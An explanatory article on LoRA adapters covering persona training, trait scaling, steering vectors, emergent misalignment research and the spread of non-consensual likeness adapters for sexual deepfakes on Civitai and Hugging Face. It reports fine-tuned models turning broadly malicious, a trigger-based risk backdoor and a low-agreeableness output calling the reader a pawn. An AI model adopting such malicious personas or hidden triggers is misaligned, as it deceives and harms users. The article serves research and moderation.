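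Each persona starts from a "constitution", a handwritten list of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous persona's list, for instance, includes being comfortable joking about its own imperfections. Training then has two stages, both with rank-64 adapters:

1. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts while following the constitution, and the model in training answers the same prompts without seeing it. Direct preference optimisation, a method that makes one answer more likely and another less likely, then moves the model towards the larger model's answers.
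2. The resulting model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as an encyclopedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts strengthens the persona.

The file on the hub is a merge of the adapters from the two stages.

To measure the effect, Maiya's team told each model to adopt one of two traits, drawn from a list of about 150, without saying which. A second model judged from the answer which trait the first had chosen. The team used 25,000 of these choices to rank all the traits by how strongly a model preferred them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after, so the same constitution gave quite different models a similar character. The trained personas also held up better than those produced by system prompts or activation steering when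 users tried to get the model to abandon them.

Most uploaders document much less. The repository *personality-vectors-ckpt*, by the user hasiburrahman, has adapters for evil, sycophancy and mistaken medical advice, each in a "normal" and a "misaligned_2" version. Six are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and six are for an Nvidia version of Llama 3.1. The page lists the rank (32), learning rate and adapted matrices, and includes code for loading the files, but it doesn't describe the training data or explain how the two versions differ.

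The adapters use rank-stabilised LoRA, which multiplies BA by α/√r instead of α/r. Here α is 64, so the multiplier is about 11.3 instead of 2. Software that ignored the rank-stabilised setting would apply the adapters at less than a fifth of their intended strength.

### Turning a trait up and down

To change the strength of a behaviour, one multiplies the adapter's whole update by a coefficient λ:

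W = W₀ + λ(α/r)BA

As with any task vector, scaling an adapter by a value between 0 and 1 moves the base model part of the way to the trained model. A value above 1 exaggerates the trait, and a negative value pushes the model in the opposite direction, as when Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a toxicity vector. *Persona Cartography*, a 2026 project, applies this arithmetic to adapters for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) on models with 4 to 32 billion weights.

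How much a coefficient changes a model's weights depends on the size of the adapter's update. Few uploaders report this size, but persona-shattering-lasr does on the hub page *20Feb n+ (neuroticism-increasing) LoRA adapters*. The page offers one adapter for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct in four versions trained with different random seeds. The original has a size of 4.133 and the first rerun 4.148, by the same measure Aharon's team used in their audit. The same coefficient should therefore change the weights by about the same amount with either version, though not necessarily in the same direction.

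In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) report the most detailed measurements of scaling, using task vectors for the whole model instead of adapters. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct ten times, each time on 10,000 dialogues showing a high or low level of one Big Five trait. They then interviewed the models with a standard personality questionnaire, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

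Each vector was tested at 20 values of the coefficient λ between 0.1 and 2.0. The correlation between λ and the trait score was above 0.9, and agreeableness could be set anywhere from 1.1 to 4.9. The models followed instructions about equally well throughout. The trait kept growing after λ passed 1. With the low-agreeableness vector, the model wrote at λ = 1.0 that it cared only about people who could help it reach its goal, and at 2.0 it called the reader "just a pawn in my game".

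Subtraction worked less well. Taking away a "high" vector should lower the trait, and taking away a "low" vector should raise it.

| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| "High" vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| "Low" vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

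Sun and colleagues write that subtracting the low vectors raised the scores, but all five scores in the last row are lower than the unmodified model's. They also noticed that the models had begun to answer with disclaimers about being an AI without feelings, which probably lowered the scores.

Their explanation is that the vectors share a lot of content because all ten came from similar dialogues. Suppose each vector contains a common part c, for chatting like a person with feelings, and a trait part t. The high vector is then c + t and the low vector is c − t. Subtracting the low vector adds t, as intended, but also removes c. Subtracting the low vector from the high one gives 2t because the common part cancels.

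*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* proposes fine-tuning a model twice on a small dataset, once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite, and using the difference between the two weight updates to steer the model. In tests on traits such as sycophancy, this often generalised further than steering the activations.

The common part also makes traits harder to combine. When Sun and colleagues added vectors for all five traits at once, the average correlation between coefficient and score fell to 0.58, or 0.65 with DARE. Describing the personality in the prompt gave 0.83. A prompt may therefore give better control over a particular blend of traits, at least as measured by a questionnaire.

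### Steering vectors, and how an adapter can become one

Each token in a text has a vector that passes from layer to layer, and every layer adds something to it. A steering vector v is one more addition, made at a chosen layer while the model runs:

h′ = h + sv

Here h is the token's vector and s is the strength. One common way to find v, called contrastive activation addition, is to collect texts that show a behaviour and texts that don't, average the model's activations over each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a list of a few thousand numbers, even smaller than an adapter, that a program can switch on or off at any token.

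An adapter also adds a vector, but the vector depends on the input. A rank-1 adapter always pushes along the direction B, and the input determines only how far. If it pushed equally far at every token, it would be a steering vector. A rank-64 adapter can push in different directions for different inputs.

In July 2025, Wang, Engels and colleagues found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that some rank-64 adapters make almost no use of this freedom. They studied models that apply what they learned in fine-tuning to a quite different kind of question. For example, a model trained to pick the risky option in a series of choices may later describe itself as a risk-taker, although no training example used the word. Other models learned the distances from an unnamed "City 12345" to known cities and could then name the city. Others learned a function's inputs and outputs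 and could then describe the function.

The team trained adapters for Gemma 3 12B on one matrix in a single layer. They then recorded the vector that each adapter added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For each of the 780 pairs of vectors, they calculated the cosine of the angle between them. Ignoring the sign, which is negative for opposite directions, nearly all the values were close to 1, so each adapter pushed along almost the same line in both texts.

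If the adapter's effect comes from that line, a steering vector along it should have the same effect. Wang's team averaged the 20 vectors from the training example and used the result in place of the adapter. On the function task this worked in early layers, but less reliably than the adapter. Steering vectors that the team trained directly did as well as the adapters or better. The words that the direction for cautious behaviour made more likely included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

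Wang's team left one task, Risk Backdoor, out of the cosine comparison. In this task, the model learned to take risks when a trigger was present and to play safe otherwise, and the researchers hoped that it would then report having a backdoor. The adapter learned the behaviour almost perfectly, but the model couldn't report the backdoor, so there was no surprising generalisation to explain.

A steering vector trained on this task also learned to respond to the trigger, even though it was always added at the last token. This is surprising because a fixed vector would be expected to make the model risky all the time or not at all. The researchers suggest that the vector changes the last token's attention queries, which help determine what earlier text it attends to. If the trigger is present, the attention layers pick it up and pass on a push towards risk. When the researchers restored the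 original queries in all the later layers, the trigger stopped working. The evidence is preliminary, but it means that an adapter can add the same direction everywhere and still have different effects on different inputs.

The finding may not describe a typical adapter on Hugging Face. Cosines measure direction, not length, so these adapters may still have pushed much harder on some tokens than on others. Ignoring the sign also hides pushes in opposite directions. These adapters changed only one layer, while most in Liu's collection changed all the main matrices. On the city and function tasks, adapters on every layer showed almost none of the generalisation that Wang's team wanted to explain.

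### First-order steering

*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) presents a general way to turn adapters into steering vectors. It uses a first-order approximation, which replaces a curve with its tangent line, to find the fixed vector that comes closest to an adapter's effect. The adapter need not already push in one direction.

First, write the weights as a function of the coefficients. With n adapters, whose updates are ΔW₁ to ΔWₙ, every adapted matrix becomes:

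W(s) = W₀ + s₁ΔW₁ + … + sₙΔWₙ

The vector at a given layer now depends on both the prompt x and the coefficients s, so we write it as h(x, s). When all the coefficients are zero, it is the base model's vector.

Then differentiate at zero. The derivative ∂h/∂s₁ is a vector that gives how fast each entry of h changes as one begins to turn up the first adapter. For small coefficients:

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s₁ ∂h/∂s₁ + … + sₙ ∂h/∂sₙ

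This already looks like steering, since it adds one vector per adapter to the base model's activations. But the derivatives still depend on the prompt, and a steering vector has to be the same for all prompts. The last step is therefore to average over M prompts:

vₖ = (1/M) × the sum of ∂h/∂sₖ at s = 0 over the M prompts

The average is the fixed vector with the smallest total squared distance from the individual derivatives. Each adapter now has its own steering vector, and adding s₁v₁ + … + sₙvₙ to h combines their behaviours.

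A one-number example shows where this goes wrong. Let a tiny model multiply its input by 2 and then by 3, and let an adapter add s to both multipliers:

h(x, s) = (2 + s)(3 + s)x = 6x + 5sx + s²x

The derivative at zero is 5x. For x = 1 and s = 1, the true output is 12 and the approximation gives 6 + 5 = 11. The missing 1 is the s² term, which comes from the interaction between the two changes. If the prompts are x = 1 and x = 3, their derivatives are 5 and 15, and the steering vector is their average, 10. Steering then gives 16 instead of 12 for the first prompt, and 28 instead of 36 for the second.

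Kunda and colleagues prove a bound for each kind of error. For the missing curvature:

error ≤ ½ × C × ‖s‖²

C is the sum, over all entries of h, of the largest second derivatives with respect to the coefficients. Doubling the coefficients quadruples the bound, so strong steering is riskier than weak steering. The mean squared error from averaging is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the greatest distance between two inputs and Q is the maximum rate at which the derivatives change between inputs. Q also consists of second derivatives, so making second derivatives smaller reduces both bounds. The bounds cover errors in the activations at one layer, and a small error there could still affect what the model writes.

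### What HeRD-Merging adds

HeRD-Merging (Hessian regularized differentiable merging) is a way of combining adapters that tries to keep those second derivatives small. The Hessian is the table of a function's second derivatives. For two adapters, the combined update is:

ΔW(s) = s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + ηs₁s₂R

R is an extra low-rank matrix that corrects for interference between the two adapters, and η, a number between 0 and 1, sets its strength. The correction disappears if either adapter's coefficient is zero, so each adapter works as before when used alone. With three adapters there are four corrections, one for each pair and one for all three together.

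Training sets the corrections in two stages. The first stage keeps η at 1 and adjusts the R matrices to make the merged model's word probabilities match a target. The target comes from adding up the changes that each adapter makes to the logarithm of every word's probability. The second stage keeps the R matrices fixed and uses an optimiser to choose the values of η, penalising large second derivatives, differences between prompts, large corrections and departures from the target probabilities.

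The ordinary derivative at zero would miss the corrections because s₁s₂ has zero slope there. Kunda and colleagues therefore calculate how the layer responds to the whole combined update, which gives each correction its own steering vector.

The experiments covered three writing styles: long-winded analogies, bullet points, and pompous, archaic language. GPT-5.5 wrote about 10,000 training examples of each, and the team trained a rank-8 adapter for each style on three small models. They then generated 100 answers for each of the eight combinations of styles, including none, and used classifiers to check whether each requested style was present. All the steering methods acted at one layer.

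| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Mistral 7B | Gemma-4-E2B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order steering with HeRD-Merging | 64.7% | 42.5% | 32.0% | 46.4% |
| First-order steering with plain addition | 55.4% | 40.7% | 31.8% | 42.6% |
| Linear-AcT | 25.4% | 34.3% | 31.3% | 30.3% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 24.5% | 31.6% | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| ODESteer | 9.0% | 39.2% | 21.3% | 23.2% |
| Adapters merged with HeRD-Merging | 92.4% | 78.9% | 68.5% | 79.9% |
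| Adapters merged by plain addition | 89.4% | 76.7% | 68.5% | 78.2% |

First-order steering had the best average score of any steering method on all three models, but most of its lead comes from Qwen. On Gemma it beat Linear-AcT, which adjusts each activation with a formula fitted to examples, by only 0.7 points. On Mistral and Gemma, it beat every existing method in only two of the six combinations of style and model. The scores also pool results for single styles, pairs and all three together, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from combining behaviours, which the method was developed to do.

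Merging the adapters worked far better than any kind of steering, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because the merged adapters acted on every layer. When Kunda's team steered at every layer too, Qwen rose to 81.2%, but Mistral fell to 35.4% and Gemma reached only 34.3%. Steering did worst on the analogy style. On Gemma, merged adapters produced analogies 61.5% of the time and first-order steering 0.5%. A plausible reason is that an analogy has to fit the question, unlike bullet points, which look much the same in every answer, and a vector averaged over many prompts can't carry information about a particular one.

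First-order steering requires trained adapters, and anyone who has them could merge them instead and get better results. Steering makes most sense when a program needs to switch behaviours on and off within an answer, or when researchers want a single direction to study.

### What steering and fine-tuning can each express

Part of the gap may be impossible to close. In March 2026, Adila, Cooper and colleagues showed in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions, even though small changes made by the two methods look much alike.

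The difference comes from the skip connection, which carries a token's vector around a layer's calculations and adds it to their result. In simplified form, the output is x + WF(x), where x is the token's vector, F(x) holds the features that the MLP computes, and W is the MLP's last matrix. Fine-tuning W changes how the layer uses F(x) but does not change x. Steering after the layer acts on the sum, so it changes both parts together.

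Suppose a layer takes one number x and outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Inputs of 2 and −2 give 4 and −2, but the task needs 2x + F(x), which gives 6 and −4.

- Fine-tuning can only produce x + aF(x). For the input −2, F is zero, so the output stays at −2 whatever a is.
- Steering that rescales the output would have to multiply 4 by 1.5 and −2 by 2, but it has only one multiplier.
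- A fixed steering vector would have to add 2 to the first output and subtract 2 from the second.
- Fine-tuning and rescaling together can do it, because 2 × (x + ½F(x)) = 2x + F(x).

The result applies to one layer with fixed features. Real adapters usually also change the matrices that compute F, and they act on many layers, so they can avoid the restriction. Adila's experiments also suggest that the restriction often matters little in practice. The team trained one fixed vector per layer on six reasoning tasks, and on Llama 3.1 8B the average accuracy was only 1.7 points below full fine-tuning. More flexible steering, where the added vector depends on the input, came within 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on all four models tested.

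If the two methods complement each other, using both should beat using either alone. Combining them failed at first because the adapter and the steering learned nearly the same thing. Adila and colleagues then forced the two to work in orthogonal directions. The combination scored highest in three of nine tests, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, tied for highest in two, and scored below at least one single method in the other four. The proof that the methods differ is sound, but the practical benefit of combining them looks small so far.

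These accuracy tests also don't explain why steering copied the writing styles so poorly. Adila's vectors were trained directly on their tasks, whereas Kunda's are averages taken from finished adapters. A good steering vector for a style may exist even if averaging doesn't produce it.

### Does an adapter change only the behaviour it is named for?

An adapter that shifts activations in the same direction on every text is unlikely to affect only the subject it was trained on. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found moderate to high overlap between the shifts on training prompts and those on unrelated test prompts.

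For many personality traits this is harmless or even the aim. Maiya's personas left scores on common benchmarks unchanged. Sun and colleagues found that their personality vectors hardly affected the model's activations on school maths problems. But training on harmful examples can have much wider effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

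An adapter can have more side effects than full fine-tuning, even though it is a smaller change. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found one such case in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code and asked it eight open questions that didn't mention code. With a rank-32 adapter, 3.4% of the answers were coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. Their explanation is that adopting a generally malicious persona is a shortcut to predicting insecure code, and a model that can change all its weights doesn't need the shortcut.

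The difference between adapters and full fine-tuning on insecure code isn't a general rule. When Drake and Eberstadt trained on openly harmful medical advice instead, about 19% of the fully fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. They had seen the difference on insecure code mainly in this one model, and the two methods also used different learning rates.

A direction in the activations also helps cause the bad behaviour. Adding it to a related model that had not been trained on the harmful data produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, against about 1.1% for random directions. Removing it from a model trained on openly harmful data cut the rate from 21% to 10%. But steering a model away from this direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised the rate from about 19% to 28%, apparently because the training produced the same behaviour by another route.

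Researchers disagree about how often narrow training has such effects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the intended task, so stopping training earlier could often prevent it. Some repositories, such as hasiburrahman's, include checkpoints from partway through training, so a user could look for one that has the named behaviour without the side effects.

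*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, July 2026) tested how robust emergent misalignment is by trying to switch it on and off. The team used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer and a safe one written by GPT-4o. One model had a single rank-1 adapter, the lowest possible rank, and another had rank-32 adapters on all the main matrices. Each went through three rounds of training that alternated between risky and safe answers, starting with either kind. During training, the team regularly asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and another model judged whether the answers were coherent and whether they were misaligned.

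Training on risky advice made both models broadly misaligned. At first, only 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse this, and a second round of risky advice had little effect, so the models appeared to have become resistant to it.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. The models had apparently responded to the answers' length as well as their recommendations.

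Rao's team also looked for a sign of misalignment in the adapter itself. Earlier work on rank-1 adapters had reported that the adapter's direction turns sharply at about the moment a model becomes misaligned. Rao's team saw one such turn, around step 200 of the first round, but it didn't coincide with a change in behaviour, and later rounds showed only irregular swings. Watching an adapter's weights during training may therefore give no useful warning of misalignment.

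Rao's team concludes that emergent misalignment is real but more brittle than earlier papers suggested. The evidence for brittleness comes from one base model and mostly one dataset, and it weakens claims about how easy misalignment is to reverse more than the claim that a narrow adapter can cause it. The team also saw no strong change on StrongREJECT, a common safety benchmark of harmful requests, because the adapters made the model give harmful answers to harmless questions rather than stop refusing harmful ones. Someone who checks a downloaded adapter only by sending it dangerous requests could therefore miss the problem.

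## Adapters that imitate real people: Civitai and Hugging Face

A likeness adapter makes an image model reproduce one person, usually a woman. People use these adapters to make sexual images of that person without their consent. This is the best-documented harm from shared adapters, and it comes from adapters that work as intended.

Image models such as Stable Diffusion turn a written prompt into a picture by removing random noise step by step. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) note in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that these models can produce sexual images from simple prompts but are worse at depicting a specific named person. An adapter trained on photographs of that person lets the model depict them in whatever scene the prompt describes. The sample pictures on an adapter's page can all be ordinary portraits, so they don't reliably show how people use the adapter.

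Most public likeness adapters used to be on Civitai, a site for sharing customised image models that opened in late 2022. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes the site's main novelty as an easy web interface, with large sample images for each model and social features such as ratings and comments. By November 2024 the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026).

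### Counting the adapters

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted models that imitate real people by listing every model on Civitai tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four in five also had the tag "LoRA".

Uploaders choose the tags themselves, so the count misses likeness models without this tag and may include a few that don't belong. Hawkins and colleagues looked at the tagged models and found that nearly all were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people, and most had the person's name as their title. The number of downloads is a weaker guide to harm, because one person may never use a downloaded file while another makes thousands of images with it. The team generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't measure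 how many of the models produce convincing or sexual ones.

Their finding that 96% of likeness models target women comes from a second, smaller count. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models whose names included "Stable Diffusion" or "Flux" (a newer open image model, released in August 2024). They removed models with few downloads and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand.

| Models made to depict a real person | Hugging Face | Civitai |
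|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion variants | 11 of 3,872 | 799 of 7,119 |
| Flux variants | 186 of 1,286 | 1,085 of 3,072 |

Of these 2,081 models (2,083 in the team's breakdown by gender), 2,008, or 96%, depicted women. Ghosh and colleagues apply that percentage to all of the nearly 35,000 models in the first count, which is more than the data support. The tags in that count also suggest an imbalance, however, with 6,883 models tagged "female" and 99 tagged "male".

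Flux seems to have made the problem worse. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in the month of its release, and by December 2024 about 44% of the new Flux adapters in the Civitai sample imitated a real person.

Not all of the targets were famous. More than 1,000 of the celebrity models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

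Many uploaders said they had used as few as 20 photographs, although some of the most popular models used about 200. Hawkins and colleagues also cite an online tutorial that advertised training in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. That time is the tutorial maker's claim rather than a measurement, but even if training took several hours, a hobbyist with a good home computer could do it.

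Civitai's rules at the time banned sexual pictures of real people on the site but didn't clearly ban models that could make them. An uploader could therefore comply by choosing non-sexual sample images. About 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", and some descriptions were more direct. For example, one adapter for an adult performer came with a note that its training data would bias it towards explicit pictures.

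### Paying for a likeness

Civitai users who couldn't find the adapter they wanted could pay someone to make it. In 2023 the site introduced "bounties", public requests with a reward in Buzz, a virtual currency that users could buy for real money. One early bounty asked for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online, according to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People*.

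Ghosh's team collected 4,847 bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. Adapters were the most common request, with 2,984 bounties (62%), followed by finished images with 1,475. To find requests for deepfakes of real people, the team had GPT-4.1 read the bounties and a person check the ones it flagged. They found 323, about 7% of the total. Women were the target in 289 of them (89%) and men in 31.

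People requesting deepfakes asked for adapters more often than people posting bounties in general. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* puts the share of deepfake requests seeking adapters at 86%. A buyer can use an adapter to make any number of pictures and can pass the file on. Rewards averaged five or six dollars across the marketplace, though some requesters paid extra outside the system.

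Only 24 of the 323 deepfake requests had an example picture that Civitai rated as adult. The other 299 therefore counted as safe for work, but that doesn't show what the buyers did with the result. The team probably missed some requests with adult pictures, because GPT-4.1 refuses to process very explicit images and classified those bounties from their titles and descriptions alone.

Civitai put a notice on some bounties for real people, limiting them to safe images and non-commercial use. The notice appeared on 86% of the safe-for-work deepfake requests but only 58% of the adult ones. In August 2024 the site banned bounties for real people, but users kept posting them, and Ghosh and colleagues still found deepfake bounties there when they wrote up their results.

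### The bans of 2025

Pressure from payment processors had more effect than Civitai's earlier rules. In spring 2025, it led Civitai to ban several kinds of sexual content, as 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai left likeness models online but made them harder to find and stopped creators from earning money with them.

This didn't satisfy the processors. On Monday 19 May, Civitai announced that it would have to stop taking card payments that Friday, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Users would then not be able to buy Buzz or start new memberships.

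Three days after that announcement, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) banned every model and image based on a real person. The ban covered private individuals as well as celebrities, even if the images weren't sexual. It also applied to fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character has Harrison Ford's face. Civitai mentioned new laws in the United States and Europe, but also wrote that the change was required to continue talks with "specialist payment partners" and had to be finished that week. Tensor.Art, a similar site, also restricted models of celebrities under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

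Civitai later deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who had collected data from the site. 404 Media reported the figure in July 2025 in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

By then, users had copied many of the files. They had begun organising on Discord earlier in May, and Civitai's announcement gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their models before deletion. Adapters are small enough to copy in bulk, and some users shared a program that moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models there. Their pages had generic names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them.

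### Matching the copies by hash

The copies could still be traced because renaming a file doesn't change its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Civitai used SHA256, a standard method that produces a 64-character string for a file of any size. Identical files always give the same string, and changing even one number in a file gives a completely different one.

Suppose someone downloads an adapter listed on Civitai under an actress's name and uploads it to Hugging Face as "Test model". The new page doesn't mention the actress, but the file's hash still matches the one recorded for the Civitai listing.

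Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a spreadsheet with the name, former address and hash of each deleted model. The people archiving the models had built a website where users could search for a model by any of those three details. Each result described the model, showed sample images and linked to the copies on Hugging Face. 404 Media's reporter searched the website using the researchers' data and followed the links, so the investigation relied partly on the archivists' index.

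Hubs could use the same fingerprints to block copies. Each would hash every new upload and compare the result with a shared list of hashes from files that other hubs had removed. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) recommends sharing identifiers or hashes in this way. The check takes little computation and would catch an exact copy under any name, but it would miss a new adapter for the same person or a slightly altered version of an old one. To catch those, a hub would have to compare the weight updates or run the adapter and look at the pictures.

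### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face didn't respond to 404 Media's requests for comment. The following week, its head of communications told Transformer, for the article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report such content to its safety team. She didn't answer further questions about whether the company was itself looking for the models.

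According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite multiple removal requests.

It was unclear whether Hugging Face's rules banned likeness models. 404 Media found a ban on sexual content "created without explicit consent" but no explicit ban on models that imitate real people. An adapter isn't itself sexual content, and whether it produces any depends on the user. A few months earlier, Hawkins and colleagues had quoted a broader clause against content published without the consent of the people it represents, and concluded that every model of a real person they had found on Hugging Face probably broke it. They cite a 2023 version of the policy, so the wording may have changed before 404 Media's report.

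### What was still online in 2026

Despite Civitai's ban, deepfake requests and responses to them were still available on its site in early 2026, according to Biometric Update, which cites MIT Technology Review.

Wang and colleagues conducted the broadest survey since the ban. They searched eight hubs, including Civitai and Hugging Face, for image models advertised for purposes that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. By 31 May 2026 they had found 23,947, of which 95% were LoRA adapters and 935 imitated real people. For 16 of those 935, the uploader named an online content creator as the target and said the training pictures came from that person's social media accounts.

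The figure of 935 isn't comparable with the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues found. Wang's team searched by keyword and included only models whose pages openly advertised the purpose, so they would have missed a copy called "Test model". They describe their total as a lower bound.

They also examined an archive site that lists models from many hubs and publishes no content policy. Civitai had already removed 997 of the 8,318 models they collected there, but people could still reach them through the archive. These covered every kind of prohibited content, not only likenesses. For many models, the archive stores only the description and a link, while the file is on Hugging Face. The team traced 3,820 such files to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had an empty model card or none, which makes it harder for other users to recognise and report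 what is in them.

Wang and colleagues report a sudden migration from Civitai to this archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. They suggest the new rules may have influenced where developers published. However, all the archive's models are copies from other sites, so a bulk import by its operators would produce the same pattern. The number of new prohibited models on Civitai hardly changed, falling from 451 in April to 446 in May.

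For 41 days in early 2026, Cui's team collected posts from a 4chan board where people ask others to make sexual images of someone. Through these posts and the guides they linked to, the team found 4,216 working links to models. The uploaders described 1,451 of these models as being for adult content, and 864 of those were adapters for a specific person. Nearly all the targets (98.6%) were women.

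Almost all the adult models came through a single archive, which Cui and colleagues decline to name to avoid advertising it. Hugging Face or Civitai had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once, but people could still download them through other links. The team counted only links that still worked, so a model that had disappeared completely would rarely appear in the sample, and the 63% is not the share of deleted models that survive.

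By summer 2026, public criticism of Hugging Face had shifted from adapters to Spaces, small web applications that people run on its servers. AI Forensics (2026), a European non-profit, reported in *Unmoderated by Design* that only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of moderation. Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools undressed a woman in response to a plain six-word request. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children had referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face to ask how it had reviewed such tools before they went public.

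### Whether the law covers the file

An adapter file contains two sets of matrices and no images, so a law against sexual deepfakes may apply to the deepfakes but not to the adapter used to make them.

Hawkins and colleagues reviewed the law as it stood in early 2025 and found few attempts to restrict the models. Britain's Online Safety Act prohibited sharing deepfakes but not generating them, although the government had said it would criminalise creating sexually explicit ones. Several US states had laws on AI-generated intimate images, but no federal law prohibited making them. The EU's AI Act required providers of image generators to make their output identifiable, for example with a watermark. The EU's Digital Services Act required platforms to act on notices about illegal content, so it covers an adapter only if another law makes the adapter illegal.

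In May 2025 the United States passed the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Civitai cited the law when announcing its ban on likeness models. This is weak evidence that the law required the ban, because Civitai also removed models and pictures with no sexual content and was trying to satisfy payment companies at the time.

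The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill on sexually explicit forged images, in January 2026. In July the EU was close to banning apps that digitally undress people. Stan argues that such a ban could miss tools on Hugging Face, because they don't have to be apps. A likeness adapter would be an even harder case, because it does nothing until someone attaches it to a base model, and the same file can make an ordinary portrait or a pornographic one. Whether a ban covered it would depend on whether the law's test was what a file can do, what its uploader intended or how people use it.

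The legal risk is therefore clearest for someone who publishes a sexual image of a real person without that person's consent. The risk is less certain for someone who uploads an adapter or for the hub that stores it, and it may differ between countries.

### What the bans achieved

404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted in May 2025 that the ban would significantly hamper the production of non-consensual pornography, at least temporarily. It probably did. The 5,000 copies found on Hugging Face are about a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted. More copies probably existed, but someone looking for one now had to know about a separate index instead of typing a name into a popular site with sample images and reviews. The ban also removed a large collection from Civitai that had attracted new users and earned uploaders attention and tips.

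But the ban came late. Users had downloaded likeness models nearly 15 million times by the end of 2024, and deleting a file from a website doesn't remove it from anyone's computer. Users who already knew the archives could carry on much as before. A ban on one site can't eliminate these adapters, as re-uploading shows, but it could still reduce the harm. No study has compared how many sexual deepfakes people made before and after the ban, so its effect is unknown.

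Cui and colleagues conclude that hubs should concentrate on stopping harmful models before they are published. This may be easier because a small number of accounts upload many of the models. One user uploaded 975 of the celebrity models on Civitai, and 424 accounts held all the archived files that Wang's team traced on Hugging Face. Closing a few hundred accounts and blocking known hashes would make it much harder to upload thousands of copies, though determined people could still start again.

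Even a perfect ban on likeness adapters would leave many people unprotected. About 56% of the sexual images and videos that Cui's team collected showed people who weren't celebrities. An earlier study found only 4.7%, partly because it covered a marketplace that restricted targets to celebrities. The software has also changed, and newer editing and video tools need only one photograph of a person. An adapter needs around 20, which are easier to find for an actress than for a classmate or colleague.

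The choice of image model fits this explanation. SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion with many celebrity adapters, accounted for 36% of the fully generated images of celebrities but only 18% of those of other people. Removing adapters would therefore probably help celebrities most. Private individuals also need protection from the single-photo tools.

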